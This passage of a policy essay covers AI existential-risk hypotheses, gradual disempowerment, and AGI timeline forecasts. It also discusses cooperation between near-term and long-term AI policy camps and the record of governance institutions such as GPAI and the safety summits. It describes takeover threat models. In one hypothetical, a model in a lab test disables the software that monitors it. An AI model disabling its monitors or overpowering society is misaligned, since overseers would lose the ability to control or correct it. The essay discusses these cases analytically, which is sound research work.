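Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt and typically caused by a misaligned superintelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord made abruptness part of the definition when he wrote that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irrecoverable collapse.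 Kasirzadeh compares this to the way individually trivial greenhouse gas emissions add up to a dangerous total.

Her illustration, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights violations. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information riot. Hospitals and communications fail, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into war.

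Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her hypothesis. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that a local crisis can become global, but the world recovered, and her hypothesis requires a permanent collapse. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She considers this complexity realistic, and proposes monitoring for early signs of trouble and simulating how the harms interact. Until someone runs such simulations, the hypothesis is a possibility with no estimate of its likelihood.

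Her scenario also depends on a very large trigger, a coordinated attack on three continents' power grids, which would alarm futurists regardless of what came before it. The world fails to recover because of the accumulated harms, so futurists have a reason to support resilience, including trustworthy news and stable employment.

### From lost jobs to lost control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without a cyberattack or an AI system that seeks power. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. If AI does the work, that protection disappears. The economic and political part of their argument can stand without the cultural part, and it starts with job loss, a harm that presentists have warned about for years.

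1. Employers replace workers with AI systems, which they can copy for the cost of computing power and which bring no minimum wage or social security contributions. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that do not. Once people expect an occupation to disappear, they also stop training for it, which speeds up the change.
2. Workers lose their income, and with it their influence as customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60 per cent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, companies have less reason to make what most people want.
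3. Governments come to live on taxes on AI profits. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can afford to listen to them less. A government in this position also has less reason to educate its people.
4. Governments automate their armies, police and offices. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, but their replacements may not. Surveillance may let the authorities stop a protest before it begins.
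5. Companies use their growing wealth to win laws and public opinion over to further automation. People without wages turn to the state for support, and so depend on it just when it has stopped depending on them.
6. People may still vote, and may even live comfortably, but they can no longer change the direction of their society. In the worst case AI systems outcompete them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

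The loss could be permanent because people would no longer have the usual ways to reverse it. Strikes achieve little when nobody needs the strikers' labor, boycotts achieve little when consumers have little money, and a revolt would have to overcome an automated security force.

If the pathway is realistic, futurists have a reason to support measures against its early stages, and presentists want many of those measures anyway. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar sequence. Much of the risk management it describes comes after the technology has spread, and involves managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's social and economic needs. A trade union could campaign for income support without mentioning extinction. However, step 5 gives futurists a reason to care about what form that support takes. Kulveit and colleagues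 warn that if people depend on the state for their income, the state gains power over them. They propose some ways to slow the process, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The weakest assumption is that people as a whole lose economic power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, mainly replies that profits go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them at more than half. The result would probably be a small group of very powerful people, unless the AI was also misaligned. The notes estimate that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. That is one person's guess after a couple of days with the paper, but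 the point about ownership is good. It barely weakens the case for joint work, since presentists have long objected to concentrated power and futurists worry about it too.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing societies that move towards disaster without resisting. Both papers include feedback that makes matters worse but none that corrects them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects resistance to change the course of events, and to do so differently in countries with different institutions. This makes any single pathway less likely, but it is only limited reassurance, since by his own account the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived.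 He thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to organise, though they would need to do so before step 4.

### If the change comes suddenly

A futurist could accept all this and still think it irrelevant, because if AI went from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability within weeks, the state of the labour market beforehand might hardly matter. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes such a fast takeoff. There would be little warning, and the conventional view would still be that the decisive technology was thirty years away. Whoever built the first such system would control the process alone, and the methods for aligning it would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error.

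This is a strong objection to the accumulation argument. Harms that take decades to build up would not have had time, and the superintelligence could overpower society without it being weakened first. Such harms would matter only if they influenced who built the system and how, or left society less able to respond in the short time available.

The objection is weaker against the other routes. With no time to prepare, people would have to rely on what already existed, including alignment methods that researchers had developed on ordinary systems. If a single company controlled the outcome, the norms of the people working there would matter a great deal. A law might help, but only if it were already in force. The possibility of a fast takeoff therefore gives futurists a reason to prefer measures that take effect early, and to put methods and norms ahead of most efforts to repair particular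 harms.

On the pathway above, people gradually lose their ability to respond to problems, and the early stages may look like prosperity. This undermines an argument in the notes on gradual disempowerment that work on sudden takeover is urgent, while work on gradual problems can wait. The argument is that it could be too late to act by the time a sudden takeover became apparent, whereas gradual problems give people time to understand them and respond, perhaps with the help of powerful AI. There may also be less time than "gradual" implies. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, likens their scenario to a "slow takeoff", which is slow only compared with the usual story of sudden takeover.

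### Agreement without shared reasons

The causal argument gives futurists good reasons to support some present work, but those reasons depend on forecasts that many people reject. People can form a coalition without first agreeing on those forecasts. In the 1990s, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a similar practice in courts, which he called incompletely theorized agreement. Judges may disagree about what rights are and where they come from, yet agree that a particular person should win a case. They decide it on narrow grounds and leave the deeper question open. Such agreements are also common outside courts. For example, people agree to protect an endangered species although some value it as God's creation and others as a possible source of medicines.

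The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example of such agreement. Jacques Maritain, a philosopher involved in the discussions that preceded it, recalled that advocates of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights on the condition that nobody asked them why.

The philosopher John Rawls called a related idea an overlapping consensus. People in a free society will always hold different religions and moral doctrines, but they may all support the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons from their own doctrine. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep supporting the principles even if their own side came to power.

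Rawls was concerned with the general principles of a constitution, and Sunstein mainly with particular decisions. Presentists and futurists who cooperate on a bill are closer to Sunstein's judges, since they agree on what the bill should do and little else. Rawls's distinction helps predict whether their cooperation will last. A camp that has its own reason for wanting the law will defend it even after the other camp has lost influence, but a camp that supported it only as a favour may withdraw its support once the favour has been returned.

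### Conditions and precedents

In 2021, Stix and Maas proposed that people in AI policy with near-term and long-term perspectives make the kind of agreement Sunstein described. They consider such an agreement suitable under two conditions. First, the underlying disagreement must be intractable, either because nobody will settle it soon or because there is too little time to reason it through. Second, there must be an urgent need to address a shared practical problem.

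They thought AI policy met both conditions. The field was young, and they expected its terms and assumptions to become harder to change. Policymakers who watched experts quarrel in public might come to treat them as rival interest groups. Others were promoting the idea that AI is an arms race between countries, and public opinion seemed to be moving towards that view.

Stix and Maas used three episodes from other fields to show what unity can achieve. In nanotechnology, a 2003 public debate between Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of molecular machines, and the chemist Richard Smalley entrenched a caricature of the field as two irreconcilable camps. Stix and Maas regard this as a missed chance to involve politicians in the technology's responsible development. Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, went better. Biologists worried about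 new infectious diseases met at Asilomar in California in 1975, set shared standards for their experiments, and discussed the risks openly enough to inform later policy.

Missile defence is the most political of the three. Early plans for international control of nuclear weapons had failed by the 1950s. A group of technical and social scientists then formed around the narrower aim of opposing systems for shooting down incoming missiles, since these could push each side to build more missiles to get through. They agreed on concrete policy goals, built relationships with officials in Washington and kept in touch with Soviet scientists. Their ideas helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew thirty years later.

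These three cases were chosen as examples, so they cannot show that unity caused the successes, and Stix and Maas say only that division "may have contributed" to nanotechnology's trouble. They also do not report that the biologists at Asilomar or the missile scientists had different reasons for what they wanted. The cases therefore support presenting a united position, but the Declaration of Human Rights is a better precedent for agreement among people whose reasons conflict.

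Stix and Maas suggested four areas where such agreements might work, including norms for publishing research that others could misuse. Some people want caution because of criminals and misinformation, and others because openness could one day spread far more dangerous systems. Another area is the regulation of military AI, where activists and lawyers with both perspectives had already worked together. A third is protecting public debate from AI-generated disinformation, since a society that cannot establish facts will handle both present and future problems badly.

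The last area is protection from opaque systems that influence what people believe and do. Presentists object to companies and governments already using such systems for surveillance and manipulation. Futurists fear "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on all later ones. Both could support rules on transparency and privacy. So far, all of these areas are only places where the two camps might agree, and whether they could sign the same text depends on its wording.

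### A duty to report serious incidents

Suppose that a parliament is considering this clause, written here as an illustration:

> A company that develops or operates an AI system must report to the regulator any event in which the system caused, or nearly caused, a death, a serious injury, the failure of an essential service, or unlawful discrimination against a group of people. The company must report the event within 15 days of learning of it, and the regulator must publish a summary of each report.

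A presentist could sign it because people harmed by AI, such as defendants whom courts scored with secret software, often cannot find out what happened to them. Publicity also changes policy, because people can push for change only after someone learns of the problem. Stix and Maas mention the pushback against an algorithm that the British government used to select visa applications, and laws on AI in job interviews and on bots that do not identify themselves.

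People focused on near-term and long-term AI could support a law requiring companies to report AI failures and near misses without accepting each other's reasons. A futurist could support it because near misses may be early signs of faults that would be disastrous in more capable systems. An example would be an AI system that almost shuts down a hospital by pursuing its task in a way nobody intended. The law would also give officials practice at investigating AI and get companies used to admitting failures before much more depends on those investigations and admissions.

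Presentists and futurists would disagree about which incidents count. For example, a model being tested in a sealed laboratory environment might disable the software that monitors it, without anyone coming close to being hurt. Many futurists would say a regulator should hear about exactly this kind of incident, but the clause does not cover it. If they proposed an amendment to include it, some presentists would object that reports of laboratory tests would take up the regulator's time and advertise the power of the companies' products.

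The opposite problem arises when no single event causes the harm. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified men and 12 per cent of qualified women. If 50,000 qualified women apply, the tool wrongly rejects 1,000 more of them than it would at the men's rate, yet each rejection looks ordinary. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a focus on catastrophes and identifiable incidents leads people to underestimate harms of this kind. Their example is a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that others cannot be trusted. Every reply may be acceptable, but over many sessions the person finds it harder to consider other explanations. They present this as a risk to investigate, without assuming that repeated use is harmful. A presentist might want the law to require regular statistics as well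 as reports of events. A futurist who fears sudden disasters might consider the statistics a costly addition, but one who accepts Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would want them.

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would monitor particular sectors and share data on how harms add up, with a central authority to oversee the most advanced systems. This would cover both the recruitment tool and the laboratory test, but it would require much more than the short clause that both camps were willing to sign.

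Presentists and futurists could also disagree about what to publish. Presentists would probably want every summary to name the company and describe the fault, while futurists might want to withhold details that would help someone repeat a dangerous result.

### How such agreements fail

Stix and Maas discuss three weaknesses of their proposal, and the reporting law could suffer from each of them.

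An incompletely theorized agreement can be fragile. Because the parties never examine why they agree, they may not know where their agreement ends until a new case divides them. Supporters of the reporting law might work together well for two years, then split over the first serious laboratory incident, each side convinced that the other had changed its position. Such cases are likely to come up often because AI changes quickly.

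The parties may also settle too early. Stix and Maas regard these agreements as a stopgap, and warn that a hurried deal on one policy could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. With more discussion, the two camps might have found that both wanted independent tests before release, which could prevent some incidents that the reporting law only records. With a law already in force, politicians may feel they have dealt with the matter.

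Stix and Maas call vague wording the worst of both worlds. People who cannot agree on a policy may agree that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", but this gives them no rule to enforce and no open debate about their differences. Many published codes of AI ethics have drawn this criticism. Replacing the clause's list of events with "significant harm" would attract more signatures, but companies would then decide for themselves what to report. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements to stay close to specific, actionable policies. Specific wording is harder to negotiate because it brings out disagreements, such as the one over laboratory tests, while the parties can still walk away.

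They also admit that their two conditions are open to dispute. Someone who sees no urgency in AI policy, or who expects to win the argument soon, has no reason to set a disagreement aside.

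## How disagreement about timelines changes the overlap

How urgent a shared problem looks depends largely on when a person expects AGI. The choice of measures does too, because some take years to set up. During 2026 many forecasters moved their expected date for AGI much closer, while others still expect decades of gradual change.

### What a forecast has to specify

A timeline forecast consists of a milestone, a date, and the probability of reaching the milestone by that date. "AGI by 2030" has no probability and leaves AGI undefined. Suppose two people both give AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. If one quotes 2028 and the other quotes 2040, they seem to disagree by twelve years even though their forecasts are the same.

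Many readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made a similar mistake. The scenario describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and they took that as the date its authors expected. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds of arrival) were somewhat later. The median is later than the most likely year when a forecaster thinks AGI may well come soon but could also take a very long time.

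Milestones cause more confusion than probabilities. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses three:

- An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
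- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

Someone who expects an SAR in 2027 and someone who expects TED-AI in 2030 may not disagree, because they are predicting different milestones. TED-AI clearly meets Baum's definition of long-term AI, but an SAR may not, since it might be good at AI research and little else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that people also put dates on AI's effects in the physical world, on a visible takeover, and on a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A law or treaty would have to be in place before the point of no return, which could pass while daily life still looks ordinary.

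Forecasts of harm also differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with one by a panel of experts. Amodei has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 per cent, while the panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. Extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, so the disagreement is wider than the gap between these numbers.

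### The record of earlier forecasts

When Baum proposed the medium-term AI hypothesis in 2020, he plotted the results of four surveys of AI researchers published between 2011 and 2018. The earliest survey, his own, had asked about superhuman AI, and the other three about human-level AI. He plotted each survey's median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of reaching the milestone. These dates spanned many decades, and the earliest dates were close enough to the present that Baum thought long-term AI might arrive within 25 years. He doubted that the respondents, mostly computer scientists, were experts on this question, or that anyone was. He therefore could not determine from the surveys whether the medium term would last ten years or a hundred.

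Individual forecasts made before 2021 varied just as much. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and reached a median forecast of 2050.

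Recent forecasts are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

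| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
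| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result favors his view, but he reports his own errors as fully as other people's. Most of the errors concern what AI can do. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Someone who thinks society absorbs AI slowly would predict roughly this combination of very fast technical progress and little change in the wider economy.

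*AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate forecasts, although it predicted faster progress overall than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July. At 65 per cent, the scenario's rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

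### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project again moved its forecasts earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that an SAR would probably arrive during 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected an SAR soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself.

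The group used several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", the judgement needed to pick promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much staff say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's own model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These dates span about a year and a half, but several of the methods start from recent figures about one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The model also has a poor recent record. In August, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures implied in November, and the group has not settled why the model was so far off.

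Other people who follow AI closely moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worried that some people were starting to expect superintelligence that year. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

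There are reasons for caution about these dates. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also noted that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. In *Common Ground*, a joint text from November 2025, the *AI 2027* group and its critics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed that AI's test scores overstate its usefulness in real work. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI could beat people on a test of repairing software and still be unable to replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* group thought the gap between test scores and usefulness was smaller, and that some tests were important evidence of how close AI was to automating its own research.

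The forecast for 2027 depends heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing what to try. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's model, once adjusted to METR's estimate, AI already has the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. But AI could also speed up research by doing much of the labour while people still make those choices. When a superhuman AI researcher arrives would then depend on how soon AI learns to make them itself, and the speed-up so far is only indirect evidence of that.

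### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month that *AI 2027* came out. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people took a long time to find uses for those technologies and reorganise their work. They accept that AI could eventually automate most intellectual tasks, but expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Much of people's work would then be controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

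Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Whether a system can do everything people can do depends partly on its surroundings, so developers would have to learn from its use in the world, which takes time. They therefore don't expect self-improving AI to become superintelligent quickly. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI did come to improve itself without people. In a later guide to their essay, published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find, partly because a person committed to one worldview has trouble understanding another.

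Even so, the two groups found a good deal to agree on in *Common Ground*, which has eleven points.

| Subject | What both groups accepted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology | Whether it stops being normal shortly before strong AGI |
| Strong AGI within a decade | It would not be a normal technology | Whether it will happen |
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much test scores reveal about real work |
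| Reliability | AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, in 2029 | Whether developers will fix this within about ten years |
| Overall importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will soon follow |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only defence | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
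| Critical systems | Current AI should not control them on its own | Whether people should ever hand them over |
| Transparency | Developers should disclose safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training | Nothing stated |
| Government | It needs the expertise to follow the industry | Nothing stated |
| Spread through the economy | It is generally good | How far slow adoption limits AI's effects |
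| Secret, rapid self-improvement | It would be dangerous, so information must reach the public | Whether self-improvement would be rapid at all |

Some of the shared forecasts looked doubtful within a year. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had signed a forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but their November 2026 odds on TED-AI, a very similar milestone, are hard to reconcile with it. The groups also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By October 2026, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Whether that counts as independent discovery depends on how much the people who chose the problems contributed, but few readers of the joint text would have expected it so soon.

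The recommendations have held up much better, because the two groups chose measures that made sense to them however AI developed. Narayanan and Kapoor can want companies to publish their safety incidents without believing in an intelligence explosion. The joint text's weakness is that it does not address a pause, which the AI Futures Project now considers the most urgent measure.

### Short and long timelines

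Short timelines bring futurist concerns into the years that presentists already care about. In the toy model of the two camps' interests, an early enough date for AGI removes the dead zone. A futurist who expects an SAR next year and a presentist who worries about next year's job losses are thinking about the same companies and mostly the same products.

However, this only helps if the presentist believes the forecast. Presentists tend to want certainty as well as urgency, and a date that experts moved by a year or more within a few months offers little certainty. An unconvinced presentist may see the new forecasts as the same distraction as before, with an earlier date. Short timelines can also make futurists worse partners. Someone who expects humanity to lose control within a year has little patience for a two-year campaign on hiring software, even if its success would leave a useful regulator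 in place.

Short timelines also weaken the causal arguments that rely on slow changes, such as the spread of professional norms and the training of officials. Efforts that already exist or could start within months remain valuable.

Long timelines leave time for all of this, but make it more likely that today's safety methods and laws will be outdated when AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor think a gradual route to strong AGI would end too far in the future for people to reasonably foresee and plan for. This is close to Baum's description of a dead zone. Narayanan and Kapoor still support many measures that futurists want, but for their benefits over the next decade or two.

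### Five measures

The value of a measure can depend on timelines because it may take too long to set up, or may bring benefits only if AGI is near. Suppose a reporting law takes one year to come into force and a treaty takes five. One person sees a 15 per cent chance of AGI within one year and a 70 per cent chance within five, while another sees chances of 1 and 10 per cent. The first person therefore gives the law an 85 per cent chance of being in force before AGI, and the treaty a 30 per cent chance. The second gives them 99 and 90 per cent. The two could easily campaign together for the law, but they would judge the treaty very differently.

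The ratings in this table are rough judgements on the same lines.

| Measure | If AGI is two years away | If AGI is decades away | Dependence on timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Useful if it starts within months | Useful, and more so as records build up | Low |
| Independent evaluation | Useful, above all for models still inside the company | Useful, above all for products people already use | Low for the measure, higher for what to test |
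| Whistleblower protection | Useful at once | Useful | Very low |
| Multi-year treaty | Probably too late without a pause | Useful if its members can revise it | High |
| Immediate pause | Possibly decisive | Costly, with little clear benefit | Very high |

Whistleblower protection depends least on timelines because it requires neither a new agency nor a view about which danger matters. It protects an employee who reveals that a company is secretly letting AI improve itself as well as one who reveals that a company hid evidence of discrimination. *Common Ground* calls for stronger protection, with no reservations from either group.

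Incident reporting and independent evaluation are nearly as robust, but people with different timelines would design them differently. If AGI is close, the most important model may be one that a company uses only internally, so evaluators need access during training and the regulator needs to hear about laboratory incidents. If AGI is far off, it makes more sense to spend money on monitoring AI in the hospitals, workplaces and courts that already use it. A law could cover both, but a small agency would have to choose where to start.

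A treaty is a poor choice for someone with short timelines unless something else delays AGI first. Baum thought even a modest treaty might be too much to ask, because countries differ so widely in their access to AI. Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. The pause would postpone AGI, giving diplomats the years they need to negotiate.

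People disagree most about the pause. If an SAR is likely in 2027 and nobody knows how to align it, as Lifland and colleagues believe, a delay could prevent a catastrophe. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the same delay would hold back a technology whose spread they consider generally good, to avert a danger that is not imminent. Sceptics can add that the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, and that companies have since built far more capable models without the disaster it feared. Support has nevertheless grown beyond safety campaigners. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Slowing and stopping are different policies, so a specific proposal for a pause might not have majority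 support.

Mowshowitz thinks a plan should work whether the crucial events come by 2027 or later. He thinks whistleblower protection, reporting and evaluation would still make sense if they come later, but he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. The measures that both camps can most easily support may therefore be far from enough if timelines are short.

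### Whether a medium term remains

For someone who expects AGI within two years, the medium term is hardly a separate period any more. Under Baum's definitions, there is no medium term left if companies can reach AGI by continuing what they already do. If they need a breakthrough, perhaps one that AI itself finds, the medium term is the months before it. Such a person would still say that there was a medium term as seen from 2020, but that it will have lasted about seven years and is nearly over. On this view, the institutions that matter when AGI arrives will mostly be ones founded during those years.

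For someone who expects AGI to take decades, "medium term" covers too much. It puts next year's office software in the same period as whatever precedes AGI in 2060. Such a person would do better to separate the next ten years or so, when today's companies, laws and techniques will probably still be recognisable, from the later years, about which nobody can say much. Baum's hypothesis is most likely to hold in the first ten years, provided that some of what people set up then lasts long enough to affect AGI.

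## Governance institutions

Baum found the strongest support for his hypothesis in governance institutions, which tend to last and can be hard to change. His example in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* was the United Nations Security Council. Its five permanent members still reflect the outcome of the Second World War because countries cannot reach the consensus needed to change them. If Brazil and India gained seats, for instance, Argentina and Pakistan might object. Baum also pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarised climate science for governments since 1988 and was still active and important when he wrote.

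AI institutions are much younger, so nobody knows yet whether any will last for decades. But several have already faced new governments and great changes in AI since they were founded, which is a fair first test of their durability.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Baum's example of a young institution that might last was a panel proposed by Canada and France, which became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020. Its early documents listed privacy, trust, human rights, equity and the future of work, and gave no sign of interest in AGI. Baum thought long-term issues could still enter its work if people who cared about them took part. He was encouraged by the involvement of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on short-, medium- and long-term governance.

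The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) survived, but not in the form its founders planned. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) describes what went wrong. Canada and France wanted an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The first Trump administration at first stayed out, then joined in 2020, partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The name changed from "panel" to "partnership" because the administration wanted no association with climate change. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran all the substantive work, so other members felt that the institution belonged to its two founders. Contributions were small or voluntary, and staff kept leaving. The experts thought their job was to recommend policy, but several governments insisted that they only supply practical tools.

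Meanwhile the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that hosted GPAI's secretariat, was doing the practical work, including defining AI and building a system to track AI incidents. In July 2024 the two merged their AI work under GPAI's name, forming a partnership of 44 countries (OECD, 2024). The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) lists lower costs and less duplication among the merger's aims. Membership has since grown to 46 countries and the European Union (EU), with more than 500 experts (OECD, *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*). New members pay €20,000 a year, which gives GPAI some of the steady income it used to lack.

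GPAI still works mostly on near-term questions. Its ministers acknowledged the risks of "advanced AI systems" in their 2024 declaration (GPAI, 2024). The summary of their February 2026 meeting (GPAI, 2026) lists projects on AI agents, computing capacity, company reporting and agriculture, but does not mention AGI. The Future Society remains involved, and that month it planned an event with the OECD on reporting AI incidents. People with long-term concerns did take part in GPAI, as Baum had hoped, and they worked on incident reporting, which presentists also want.

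### Summits and safety institutes

After ChatGPT's release, governments began to create institutions for futurist concerns as well. In November 2023, Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and also called for attention to bias, privacy and fairness.

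The summits have continued, but their focus has changed from host to host. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, public services and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration, but they and China signed the next one, at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counts 88 signatory countries and says the declaration's themes include wider access to AI, economic growth, science, social empowerment, and secure and trusted systems.

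The number of signatories has tripled since Bletchley, probably in part because signing commits them to so little. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes that the declaration's principles are voluntary. The summits have drifted towards vague agreements, the kind that Stix and Maas considered worst. They now focus mainly on access to AI and its economic benefits. This was not the main concern of either presentists or futurists, but it matters greatly to countries that have few computers and no leading AI company.

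Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British government said its institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI, which covered both near-term and long-term concerns. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would study serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

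In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department had it continue testing models for national security risks, such as help with biological weapons, and told it to resist foreign regulation that burdens American companies. The institutes kept testing for dangerous capabilities, so futurists lost less from these changes than the new names suggest. The changes hurt presentists more, at least in Britain, where a well-funded group of government scientists dropped bias from its remit.

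### The search for an IPCC for AI

The idea behind GPAI has fared better than GPAI's role in carrying it out. Governments at Bletchley commissioned a review of research on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the second full edition appeared in February 2026. Like the IPCC's reports, the report summarises the evidence without recommending policy.

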